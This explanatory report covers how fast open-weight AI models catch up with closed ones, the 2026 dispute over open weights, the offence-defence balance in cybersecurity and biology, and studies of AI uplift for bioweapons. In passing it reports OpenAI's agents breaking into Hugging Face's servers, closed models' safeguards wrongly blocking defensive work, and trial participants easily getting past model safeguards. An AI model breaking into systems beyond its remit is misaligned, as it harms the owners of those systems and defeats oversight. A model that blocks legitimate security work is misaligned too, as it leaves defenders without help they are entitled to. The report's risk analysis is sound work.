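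Epoch AI compares open-weight and closed models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. It compared those 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Both time spans can be right because the best closed models improve in jumps. An open-weight model may match the best closed model of four months ago and still be far behind one released last week.

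The lag of open-weight models seems to have shrunk after 2024 and then levelled off. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch AI report that found a lag of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. By October 2025, Epoch AI put the average at about three months. The later figure of four months is too close to that to show that open-weight models are falling behind again.

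AISI compared the hacking ability of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, with that of earlier closed models. Its first test used 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that normally need over ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. In the second test, each model had to attack a simulated company network by itself, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

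This is where the range of 4 to 7 months comes from. That is shorter than the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. It also warns that the hacking result cannot be extended to other capabilities. The lag in biology, for example, could be longer or shorter.

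Newer estimates of the lag are a little longer. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its hacking index, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In September it had found a lag of about seven months on a spatial reasoning test that used photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

A model can also be close to the frontier overall but well behind it in one dangerous field. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot introduced in July 2026, approached American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost. But according to The Decoder, Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive hacking in a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).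 It still did better than GLM-5.2, which CAISI had judged to be probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it was released. A test in the specific field is therefore a better guide to danger than an average over many subjects.

A lag measured in the past may not hold for the next big advance. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, from Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it doesn't claim that open-weight developers will match them after the same lag. A lag of four to seven months would put an open-weight equivalent between August and November. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in August. If Epoch AI counted back from that release, the model was level with the leading models of January or February, before the April jump. This is weak evidence, from one model and one index, that large jumps take longer to copy.

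### How quickly prices fall

Fewer people can use a capability that costs thousands of dollars than one that costs pennies. Estimates of how fast prices fall differ widely, even when they come from the same set of tests.

AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on tasks that both models always solved. Opus 4.6, a closed model from Anthropic, cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12, which is cheaper by a factor of about 2.5. The older Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, which is cheaper by a factor of about 45. If both trends continued for a year, the first would make the capability 15 times cheaper and the second about 9,000 times cheaper. In an earlier case, from January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, according to Epoch AI.

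These ratios differ so much partly because they compare different companies' list prices. A company may set a high price because customers will pay it, or a low one to attract them, so some of the difference is unrelated to technical progress. AISI used advertised prices and ran the open-weight models through other providers, so it may have paid a different amount.

The cheapest model is also not always good enough. A full attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, but V4-Pro didn't get as far as the others. Even $85 is hardly an obstacle for someone planning a serious attack. Price probably matters more to people who want to make thousands of attempts, and to defenders who have to check millions of lines of code.

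### What a few months are worth

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, calls the interval before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer". She argues that society should use this time to prepare, because trying to keep the capability scarce forever is unlikely to work. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues explain why we should expect such an interval. As training becomes more efficient, more people can afford to build a model of a given ability, but the richest developers use the same efficiency to build more capable ones. These developers therefore tend to discover dangerous capabilities first, and can warn everyone else.

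The value of the warning depends on how long the defence takes. Let D be the number of months needed to deploy a defence and L the diffusion lag in months. If defenders start work on the day the capability first appears, the period in which attackers have the capability and the public lacks the defence is

exposure = D − L, or zero if L is larger than D

Suppose a frontier model shows a dangerous ability in January and an open-weight model matches it in July. If programmers need two months to repair the vulnerable software, they finish in March, before the open-weight model appears. A building programme, such as fitting better ventilation in public buildings, might take thirty months, which would leave people exposed for two years after the open-weight model appears.

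Changing the lag has little effect on the exposure when the defence is slow. If the lag falls from six months to four, the exposure rises from twenty-four months to twenty-six, and if the lag doubles to twelve months, the exposure is still eighteen. To remove the twenty-four-month exposure, the builders would have to start two years before the dangerous ability exists, based on a forecast. For slow defences, starting early matters much more than delaying the publication of a model's weights by a few months.

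A few months could determine whether the software is repaired before attackers can exploit the weakness. If managers take five months to believe the warning and find the money, the repair is ready in month seven, and attackers have one month to exploit the weakness. AISI calls the lag "preparation time" for defenders and points out that they need access to the best closed models to use it.

A repair also has to reach users before it protects them. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. The published fixes showed attackers where the weaknesses were. The model was already open-weight, so the diffusion lag offered no protection, and users were exposed until their browsers updated. D should therefore include the time it takes to get a repair onto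 people's machines, which can be long for a hospital that cannot switch off its equipment.

The damage depends on how often people attack as well as how long the exposure lasts. For the building programme, lengthening the lag from six months to twelve would lower the chance of at least one successful attack during the exposure. The chance would fall from 18% to 14% if attacks succeed once every ten years on average, and from 86% to 78% if they succeed once a year.

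The calculation assumes that nobody can misuse the capability before it spreads. A skilled attacker may get past a closed model's safeguards in the first week, and a spy may steal the weights. The lag mainly delays people who can do neither, but these are the many unskilled newcomers Amodei worries about.

### The dispute over open weights

In July 2026, soon after Kimi K3 appeared, news reports suggested that American officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of technology firms published an open letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open-weight models. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, and PPC Land counted 77 signatories by 27 July.

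Much of the letter is about business. The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups and universities build on an advanced model without paying frontier prices, and let customers keep control of their data. On safety, they concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because nobody can recall a released model or easily trace modified copies. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that closed models can also fail or be breached, that relying on a few closed systems would create single points of failure, and that outside researchers can find and fix more flaws when they can inspect the weights.

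That same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, but their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead, CBS News reports. The incident shows that defenders sometimes need a model that won't block their work, but managed access for verified security teams might have met that need without making the same model available to everyone.

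Attackers also benefit from open weights. Ding and Anderson report that in October 2026 researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, quoted in the same article, thinks Delangue overstates this, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Delangue is assuming that D in the exposure formula is small, which is plausible for a technology company with its own security staff but much less so for a hospital.

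Amodei answered the letter on 27 July in his post for Anthropic, which had not signed it. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, along with action against industrial-scale distillation and tighter controls on chip sales to China. He also said the testing would have to be global to be effective, which means China would have to take part.

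Amodei disagrees with the signatories mainly over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more, especially in biology, where he expects the defence to take years even in the best case. He would use the tests to settle the question, but they can only show what a model can do. Whether defenders would benefit more also depends on hospitals, factories and software updates, which laboratory tests of a model don't cover.

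His position may also be less moderate in practice than it sounds. Astral Codex Ten calls it ambiguous, because the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If that happens, allowing only harmless models to be open would effectively ban the best ones.

Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run their own models, Dell sells the servers and Hugging Face distributes the weights. Anthropic sells access to closed models and loses customers when a free one is nearly as good. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but denies that this was ever his goal. Axios reports that David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business. A crackdown on distillation would likewise protect the companies whose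 models others copy, while the letter defends distillation as a normal technique. Google and OpenAI, which signed the letter, have interests on both sides because they sell closed models, as Anthropic does, but also publish some open-weight models.

Several people take positions in between. Özcan and colleagues reject the choice between open and closed, and propose that developers release a model openly only when they have credible evidence that its risks can be managed. They note that one company can openly release a model that another would consider too dangerous to publish. Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, describes himself as neutral. He values open weights because they are the only way for users to truly own an AI, and he thinks open models' lag of about six months gives closed developers time to warn the public. He doubts that open release can last, but he would not spend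 political effort on a ban beforehand because he expects one after the first serious harm anyway.

Governments had done little to settle the question by that summer. The White House had a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking risks of certain closed models, but The Next Web reported in August that the framework did not seem to cover open ones.

Since then, the biggest changes have come from China, whose companies make most of the leading open-weight models. In October 2026 its Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure or government networks. According to Ding and Anderson, Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their newest models, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship. Z.ai still published GLM-5.3, after reviewing its security and warning organisations about weaknesses in their systems.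 If such restraint continues, the lag for dangerous abilities could grow even if general abilities spread as fast as before.

DeepSeek went further in December with a written policy, which TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes. The company will place each model in one of three tiers for each kind of risk, including hacking, chemical and biological harm, and loss of control. It can release a model weaker than the best existing open-weight model, but one that equals or exceeds the best needs further analysis and approval. It will not publish the weights of a model in the top tier without documented evidence of a safety margin. It will test models without the protections of its online service, because those protections don't apply to downloaded weights. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas*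 (2026) adds that approval to offer a model online does not authorise releasing its weights for download, and that DeepSeek has not yet withheld any particular model's weights.

DeepSeek's policy resembles what Özcan and colleagues proposed, and the company has a commercial reason to keep its models open. But DeepSeek polices its own compliance, and the limit for the lowest tier depends on what other companies have already published. If a competitor released a more dangerous model, DeepSeek could release one almost as dangerous under its most lenient rules.

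## When defence can keep up with attack

Rules like DeepSeek's may delay the spread of a dangerous capability, but they are unlikely to stop it for good. Governments, banks and software companies have far more money and computing power than any lone attacker, so people often argue that defensive AI will outnumber attackers' AI and stop it. That advantage helps only if the defensive AI is protecting whatever the attacker chooses to hit. For example, a small water company that can't afford a security team gets no protection from AI models that banks use to detect card fraud, however many they run.

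### What decides the contest

Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* measures the balance in wars over territory as the ratio of the attacker's costs to the defender's. A lone attacker can often do damage for a small fraction of what it costs to prevent, but society can outspend him. If stopping an attack costs a thousand times as much as carrying it out, defenders need $10 million to stop someone with $10,000, which a rich country could easily afford. Against 10,000 such attackers, they would need $100 billion. AI could make attacks cheaper and more frequent, which would reduce the advantage of society's greater wealth.

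In software, defence can already take far more time or money than attack. AI can write a convincing but false report of a security flaw in seconds, while an expert may need days to check it, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026). An attacker could also disguise a harmful change to a program as a repair. According to research the paper cites, this attack costs about a thousandth as much as defending against it, and automated defences catch only around 62% of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 38% chance of getting through, someone who tries five times has a 91% chance of succeeding at least once. A detector that caught 99% of attempts would cut that to 5%.

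The number of targets also affects the cost of defence, though much more for buildings than for software. Fitting better locks to 10,000 buildings means paying for every building, while a software company can write one fix and send out copies at almost no cost. Users still have to install the fix, however. If 95% of 10,000 hospitals do, an extortionist who wanted money from all of them loses most of his income, but an attacker who needs only one still has 500 exposed hospitals to choose from. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that many organisations struggle with even basic security, so they may not adopt better defences in time.

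A slow response does the most damage when the harm spreads by itself. If the number of infected people or computers doubles every three days, it is 512 times as high on day 30 as on day 3, whereas a thief who steals the same amount every day has taken only ten times as much by day 30 as by day 3. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns of "flash attacks", in which AI takes over a system within minutes, before any human can react. A defending AI could react as quickly, but only if its owners let it act without asking them, and it might then cut off a hospital's network in response to a false alarm.

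An attacker usually chooses when and where to strike, so defenders have to be ready beforehand. They can reduce this advantage by getting the capability first, which the diffusion lag allows, and by fixing their own software before they sell it.

Without these practical disadvantages, AI defenders may do about as well as AI attackers. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes contests in which AI agents tried to break into each other's systems while protecting their own. When a defence counted only if the system also kept running, the attackers had no statistically significant lead. The two sides may have been equal, or there may have been too few contests to reveal a difference. The paper acknowledges that the contests leave out the long delays before real organisations, such as hospitals, install security fixes. The result is therefore better evidence of how well AI agents can defend a system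 in a contest than of how well they would protect real organisations.

### Why growth can favour attack first and defence later

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford University, argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) that the balance between attack and defence depends on the two sides' total spending as well as the ratio between them. Some definitions of the balance assume that only the ratio matters, so if $3 million of attack is just enough to beat $1 million of defence, $6 million should be just enough to beat $2 million.

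They compare it to a wall along a border. Half a wall is nearly useless because attackers can go through the gap, so a complete wall is worth much more than twice as much. France's Maginot Line did not cover the border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and German forces exploited the gap in 1940.

Their model of hacking works in a similar way. A program contains N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each at random. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it, so the expected number of useful flaws is

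A × (N − D) / N

until one side has found everything. Take a program with ten flaws. If each side finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 useful flaws. The number rises to 2.5 if each finds five, falls back to 0.9 if each finds nine, and reaches zero if each finds all ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. At first, extra effort mostly helps the attacker find flaws that the defender has missed. Later there is hardly anything left to miss.

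An AI that makes flaws easier to find has the same effect as both sides searching harder, so it would help attackers for a while, then defenders. But Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term effect ambiguous, because two automated tools may find the same flaws more often than two people would, which favours the defender.

The model partly supports the reassurance about good people's AI. If a program has N flaws and the defender always finds R times as many as the attacker, the attacker can never expect more than N/(4R) useful ones. With ten flaws, that maximum is 2.5 when the sides are equal and 0.25 when the defender finds ten times as many. However, the defender has to put this effort into the program under attack. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) similarly objects that the favourable result assumes companies will invest in defence. If they invest nothing, an attacker who keeps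 getting stronger will win.

The pattern doesn't occur in every kind of conflict. Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce it:

- A defender who fully protects a point nearly always holds it.
- With enough spending, the defender can fully protect every point.
- At some lower level of spending, at least one point is exposed.
- The whole attack fails if it fails at every point, and does real damage if it succeeds at one.

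Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defence probably fails the second condition. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of destroying its missile, and the defender fires one at each, about 2 missiles out of 10 get through, or 200 out of 1,000, so growth on both sides keeps helping the attacker. The defender can't fill the sky with interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe are far from certain, but they think a large enough swarm of defensive drones might eventually win, because drones can hover and coordinate.

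### An example with twenty flaws

A simple formula gives the chance that the attacker finds any way in at all. Suppose a program has k independent flaws. The attacker finds each one with chance a, and the defender has already repaired it with chance d. Each flaw then gives the attacker a way in with chance a(1 − d), and the chance of finding at least one usable flaw is

1 − (1 − a(1 − d))^k

If a system has 20 flaws, an attacker finds half of them and the defender has repaired half, the chance of a break-in is 99.7%. The chance falls to 64% if the defender has repaired 90% of the flaws, and to 9.5% at 99%. Most of the reduction in risk comes from the last few repairs, so a defender can repair many more flaws and still be likely to suffer a break-in.

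If AI improves both sides equally, so that a and d rise together, the results follow Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker finds a usable one among 20 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

The attacker does as well when both sides find 90% of the flaws as when both find 10%.

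These figures hold only if the list of flaws is fixed, one flaw is enough to get in, and each repair works and reaches the target. In practice, programs gain new flaws as people add code, and repairs arrive late. If the defender has written a repair for 99% of the flaws, but each repair has only a 90% chance of being on the target's computers, d is about 0.89 and the chance of a break-in rises from 9.5% to 67%. If an attacker doesn't care which organisation he hits, and fifty organisations with different software each have a 9.5% chance of a break-in, he has a 99% chance of getting into at least one.

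Defenders can also design their systems so that an attacker needs more than one flaw to break in. If two layers fail independently, each 9.5% of the time, an attacker has about a 0.9% chance of getting through both. A second layer adds little when each fails 99.7% of the time, because the attacker would still get through both about 99.4% of the time.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, expects that programmers will eventually use AI to find all the flaws in a program before they release it. He makes this argument in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), his reply to a scenario in which a superhuman AI wipes out humanity, and admits that it is more optimistic than the mainstream view in computer security. Part of his evidence is a falling trend in errors per thousand lines of code, which he took from a survey by an AI research tool and which assumes that programmers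 use the best security techniques. Many hospitals and factories run old software written without those techniques, so they could remain vulnerable long after new programs are safe.

### Why a pathogen is different

Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work, and disease doesn't seem to meet their conditions. A programmer who finds a software flaw can usually remove it, but after scientists find out why people are vulnerable to a virus, somebody still has to develop a vaccine or treatment, manufacture it and get it to each person. Some people will refuse it, and it may not fully protect the others.

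Defenders also have no fixed list of diseases to work through. A vaccine against one virus may do nothing against another, and an attacker may be able to alter a virus that people are already immune to. Defenders therefore can't expect more effort to eventually leave attackers with nothing to find. Measures that work against many diseases at once, such as cleaner indoor air, come closest to full coverage.

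Finally, the formula treats each target separately, but infected people infect others. A hospital that has repaired its software stays safe when the hospital next door is hacked, provided their networks are separate, but in an epidemic one unprotected town can keep reinfecting its neighbours. Doubling the number of scientists on both sides might help either defenders or attackers, and the flaw model gives no reason to expect defenders to win in the end.

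### Building the defence first

If defences take years, one answer is to start on them before anyone has the weapon. Bostrom calls this differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protective ones arrive first. The overall pace of invention doesn't have to fall.

One invention can be both dangerous and protective. A tool that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, and the same biology can be used to make a vaccine or a weapon. Researchers may also have more reason to work on attacks. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified 1,162 citations in 16 review papers on the security of AI systems and found 1.24 attack papers for every defence paper. In another 21 surveys, the average ratio was 2.15. Zhang does not claim the numbers should be equal,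 since defenders need to know their weaknesses. These papers are also about attacks on AI rather than attacks with it, but researchers don't seem to put defence first by default.

Buterin developed a version of the idea, which he calls d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants to speed up defensive technologies that do not depend on a central authority. The name plays on "e/acc" (effective accelerationism), whose supporters want faster technological progress in general. Buterin sympathises with them but thinks the direction of progress matters as well as the speed. He also complains that far too many plans to save the world involve giving a few people enormous power and hoping they will use it wisely.

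He argues that easy defence is good for freedom, because people who can protect themselves need a powerful protector less. His favourite example is Switzerland, whose mountains helped it survive with a government that leaves much of its power to the provinces. Mountains alone do not guarantee this outcome, since Afghanistan has them too.

The proposal covers physical infrastructure, disease, computer security and false information. Solar panels, for instance, could keep a village powered if an attack cut off the grid. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin says the aim is to "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves". This is his alternative to the universal surveillance that people often propose for Bostrom's vulnerable world. Such defences also work against an attacker nobody has heard of, which is an advantage over policing when the attacker acts alone.

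Someone has to pay for these defences, though. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, which covers global problems, Buterin said that many defences against disease require no authoritarianism and at most $5 billion of public money, yet governments are not building them. Private owners have little reason to build them either. A landlord who cleans the air in an office pays the full cost, but much of the benefit goes to people the workers would otherwise have infected at home.

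Buterin suggests in *d/acc* (2025) that the law could get round this by making owners liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Owners would then have a financial reason to secure their equipment. This might work for a large data centre, but liability could bankrupt a small hospital that couldn't afford good security. The rule also needs courts that can enforce it, so even a decentralised defence relies partly on the state.

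The criticism Buterin finds most compelling is that these defences could take too long to build. The world could build them all in fifty years, but his critics think AI as capable as people could be only about three years away, and superhuman AI another three years after that. He accepts that d/acc alone might then be too slow. If he were convinced that liability rules would not be enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two to give defenders time.

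### Whether a strong defence makes up for a weak one

Buterin has also argued that areas that favour defence can compensate for one that favours attackers, so a single such area isn't a failure. Cannons made castles obsolete, he said, but it isn't clear that physical warfare as a whole favours attackers more than it did a thousand years ago.

Strong cyberdefence does not stop a pandemic. If attackers can choose between hacking and disease, better computer security may lead the most determined of them to choose disease.

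A strong defence compensates for a weak one only when the attacker has to beat both. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past one defence and a 50% chance of getting past another. If the attacker must get past both, the attack succeeds 5% of the time. If getting past either is enough and the attacker tries both, it succeeds 55% of the time. Making the strong defence perfect would reduce this only to 50%.

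An army that wants to conquer a country usually has to get past several defences. After its cannons knock down the castle, it still has to beat the soldiers, feed its own men and control the population. Someone who only wants to kill as many people as possible can stop after the first success, so we can learn little from the history of castles about Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. Computer security offers some indirect protection against disease, for example by keeping thieves from stealing the weights of a model that is too dangerous to publish.

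### Whether the balance rarely changes

Some optimists argue that the offence-defence balance has rarely changed much, even when technology has. Computing power costs about a ten-millionth of what it did in the 1970s, yet hackers have not taken over the internet. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen roughly a millionfold without any noticeable rise in biological attacks. The share of the world's population killed in war has fluctuated since 1400 with almost no long-run trend. They conclude that anyone who expects AI to be different needs strong evidence.

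This is a reasonable warning against assuming that every new tool favours attackers, but deaths in war are a poor measure of the balance between attack and defence. Governments start fewer wars when they expect to lose them, and the wars they do fight may be larger. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model of two states in which a strong advantage for defence is best for both and an intermediate balance is worst. In the intermediate case, the states spend heavily on weapons and fight large wars. When attack has a strong advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less destructive. Very different balances could therefore produce similar numbers of deaths.

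A graph of deaths would also not explain some large changes in the balance between attack and defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, recall that before the First World War most analysts failed to see that machine guns and barbed wire had given defenders a huge advantage. The armies learned this over years of trench warfare. Garfinkel and Dafoe think changes in quantity, such as more soldiers or faster discovery of software flaws, are easier to predict than new kinds of weapon, because people need experience to learn how to use and resist a new weapon. Their model may be a good guide if AI mainly multiplies what attackers and defenders already do, but there may be no useful precedent if AI makes possible an attack that nobody has tried.

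The balance between states can also stay the same while individuals become more dangerous. A country that invades another has to hold the territory and protect its own cities, and a criminal gang has to protect its computers from rivals and the police. A technology that makes attack easier therefore helps them attack but also makes them easier to attack. An attacker who expects to die and has nothing to protect gets the benefit without this drawback.

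Survivorship bias is a further problem. People who look back at their own history always find that civilisation survived, whether the danger was tiny or they were extremely lucky, so survival alone can't show that a cheap weapon capable of destroying civilisation is unlikely. This bias is much weaker for smaller disasters. If a lone attacker had killed 100,000 people, plenty of survivors would have recorded it, and no such attack appears in the record. History is therefore fairly good evidence that past technology did not give individuals that power, but poor evidence about how close the world has come to something worse.

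Even where the balance has been stable, people may have worked hard to keep it that way. Buterin makes this point about pollution in *My techno-optimism*. New technology often solves the problems that older technology caused, but the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it. Computer security has likewise held up for decades as hacking got easier, partly because companies kept paying people to repair their software, and nothing in the record suggests that they could have stopped.

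### Steering the balance

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI developed to protect against AI-enabled threats may also speed up attacks, sometimes in unpredictable ways. For example, a tool that detects weaknesses in software may help criminals exploit them. The report leaves open how to shift the balance towards safety, but asks policymakers, investors and researchers to consider whether each defensive project would do more good than harm.

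Whether a flaw-finding AI helps defenders more than attackers depends on how much of a head start defenders get and how quickly their repairs reach users. If customers take a year to install repairs, spending money on faster installation might do more good than building a better AI. Air filters are easier to judge because they are almost useless to an attacker. When an AI finds a flaw in a program, somebody can at least repair it, but biology offers no equivalent repair. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

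## What AI adds to an individual's ability to make biological weapons

The attacker's advantage in biology matters only if he can make a weapon, and very few people currently can. AI models now outscore most virologists on written questions about laboratory problems. But in the largest laboratory trial so far, beginners with AI were no more likely to complete the main tasks than beginners who had only the internet. The trial used models from mid-2025 and was too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

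### What an attacker has to get past

An attacker needs scientific knowledge, suitable materials and equipment, and enough hands-on skill to use them. Experiments often fail, so he also has to be good at troubleshooting. If he needs helpers, he has to organise them and keep them loyal. He has to hide all of this from suppliers, neighbours and the police, perhaps for years.

AI helps much more with some of these barriers than with others. A chatbot can explain a difficult article in plain language and suggest why an experiment failed, but it can't provide a laboratory. Some hands-on skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practising or watching others and find hard to put into words. AI could make secrecy easier or harder. Someone with a good AI adviser may need fewer accomplices who could betray him, but if he uses a company's model, the company can see his questions.

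A plan with many steps fails if any one of them fails. Olvera points out in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that a plan with seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, has less than a 1% chance of succeeding overall. She thinks the odds stay very low even with AI, because it helps with research, planning and finding supplies, while most of the other steps are physical. If AI made one of the seven steps certain to succeed, the overall chance would only double, from 0.8% to 1.6%.

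The same calculation shows a greater risk if AI helps a little with every step. Raising the chance of success at each step from 50% to 75% would raise the overall chance from 0.8% to 13%. The attacker may also get more than one attempt. If he could try each step three times, with a fresh 50% chance every time, he would finish the plan 39% of the time. But someone who doesn't understand his mistake will probably repeat it, so help with troubleshooting may be more useful to him than help with the original plan.

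### How Aum Shinrikyo failed at biology

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the 1995 nerve-agent attack in Tokyo, had advantages that a lone attacker would lack: thousands of members, a great deal of money and its own laboratories. A member with graduate training in biology led its biological work. Between 1990 and 1995 it tried several times to release biological agents in and around Tokyo, but as far as anyone knows these attempts killed nobody, because what it released was harmless or too weak.

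The cult's biologists could buy equipment, but they seem to have failed because they lacked the experience to tell a working product from a useless one. Discovery did not stop them. In 1993 people living near one of the cult's buildings complained about a foul smell, but the authorities learned only after the subway attack that it had come from an attempt at biological terrorism.

The cult did better with chemicals, though it made serious mistakes there too. The subway attack killed 14 people and severely injured 50, and Transformer reports that it could have killed hundreds if the cult had followed its original plan. According to Manheim, the cult's members had not worked out where or how to release the chemical.

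A modern chatbot might have caught some of these errors. The cult's scientists would still have had to ask the right questions and recognise a wrong answer, which is hard for people who don't know they have a problem. This one failure shows that money, determination and some scientific education were not enough in the 1990s, but it is limited evidence about today, when laboratory equipment is cheaper and far more people have biological training.

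### What a virology test measures

Giving an AI a written test is much cheaper and safer than observing people in a laboratory. The best-known test in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio developed to assess how well someone can solve practical problems that come up in experiments. According to the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, it has 322 questions, and about three dozen leading experts who each answered some of them averaged 22%.

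The experts' score is low partly because the marking is strict. Each question lists four to ten statements, and people get credit only if they pick all the true ones and none of the false ones. Random guessing on a five-statement question would succeed about 3% of the time.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI lets beginners do as well as experts. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind a chatbot, and "in silico" means on a computer.) The researchers, mostly from SecureBio and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, gave beginners eight sets of biology tasks. On the virology test, beginners scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% with only the internet, while experts without AI scored 22.2%.

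The improvement over the internet is large, but it was measured in only ten participants, from fields such as English and philosophy. They did the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between working with and without AI. Some of the study's participants had experience in testing AI models, so they may have been better at using them than the average beginner. The lead over the experts is less certain because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, whereas Zhang and colleagues gave the beginners up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

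The AI models often did better alone than when beginners used them. Hindustan Times reports that the latest models scored 55% to 61% on the virology test, about twice what beginners scored with help from older models. Many beginners checked the AI's answers, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that these beginners sometimes rejected good advice. The beginners were also overconfident. When they reported complete confidence, they were right only about 45% of the time with AI and 35% without it.

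One result suggests that much of the benefit came from AI's help with finding information. On a long virology design task, beginners with AI did no better than those without it. Zhang and colleagues think this was because they had given everyone the most important paper in advance. This explanation is tentative because mistakes in the instructions and refusals by some models also affected the task.

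Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. In the detailed results, however, this figure is the share who gave no indication of difficulty, so some may have had trouble and not mentioned it. Still, participants with AI would be unlikely to have scored so much higher if safeguards had blocked most of their work.

A high score on such a test doesn't show that someone could make a virus. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the test as measuring knowledge relevant to risk, not the ability to carry out biological misuse from beginning to end. The questions also come from experts, who have already identified the problem and described it in the correct terms. A beginner would have to notice that a cloudy flask meant something was wrong before he could ask about it.

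According to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, companies could once cite tests on which AI did worse than experts as evidence that their models were not dangerous. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities. Companies could no longer use the tests to rule out danger, but the high scores did not prove that the danger was real.

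### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to test how well beginners could do practical laboratory work (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Earlier hands-on studies had been short or had ten participants or fewer. This one had 153, none with more than two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates and half studied biological subjects, so they were new to laboratory work but not necessarily to science.

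The researchers assigned 77 people to work with AI and the internet, and 76 with the internet alone. Both groups first received four hours of training in using AI. The AI group could choose among the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the safety classifiers turned off. Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025. They had safety training and a fully equipped laboratory, but they were told only the goal of each task and could not ask other people for help.

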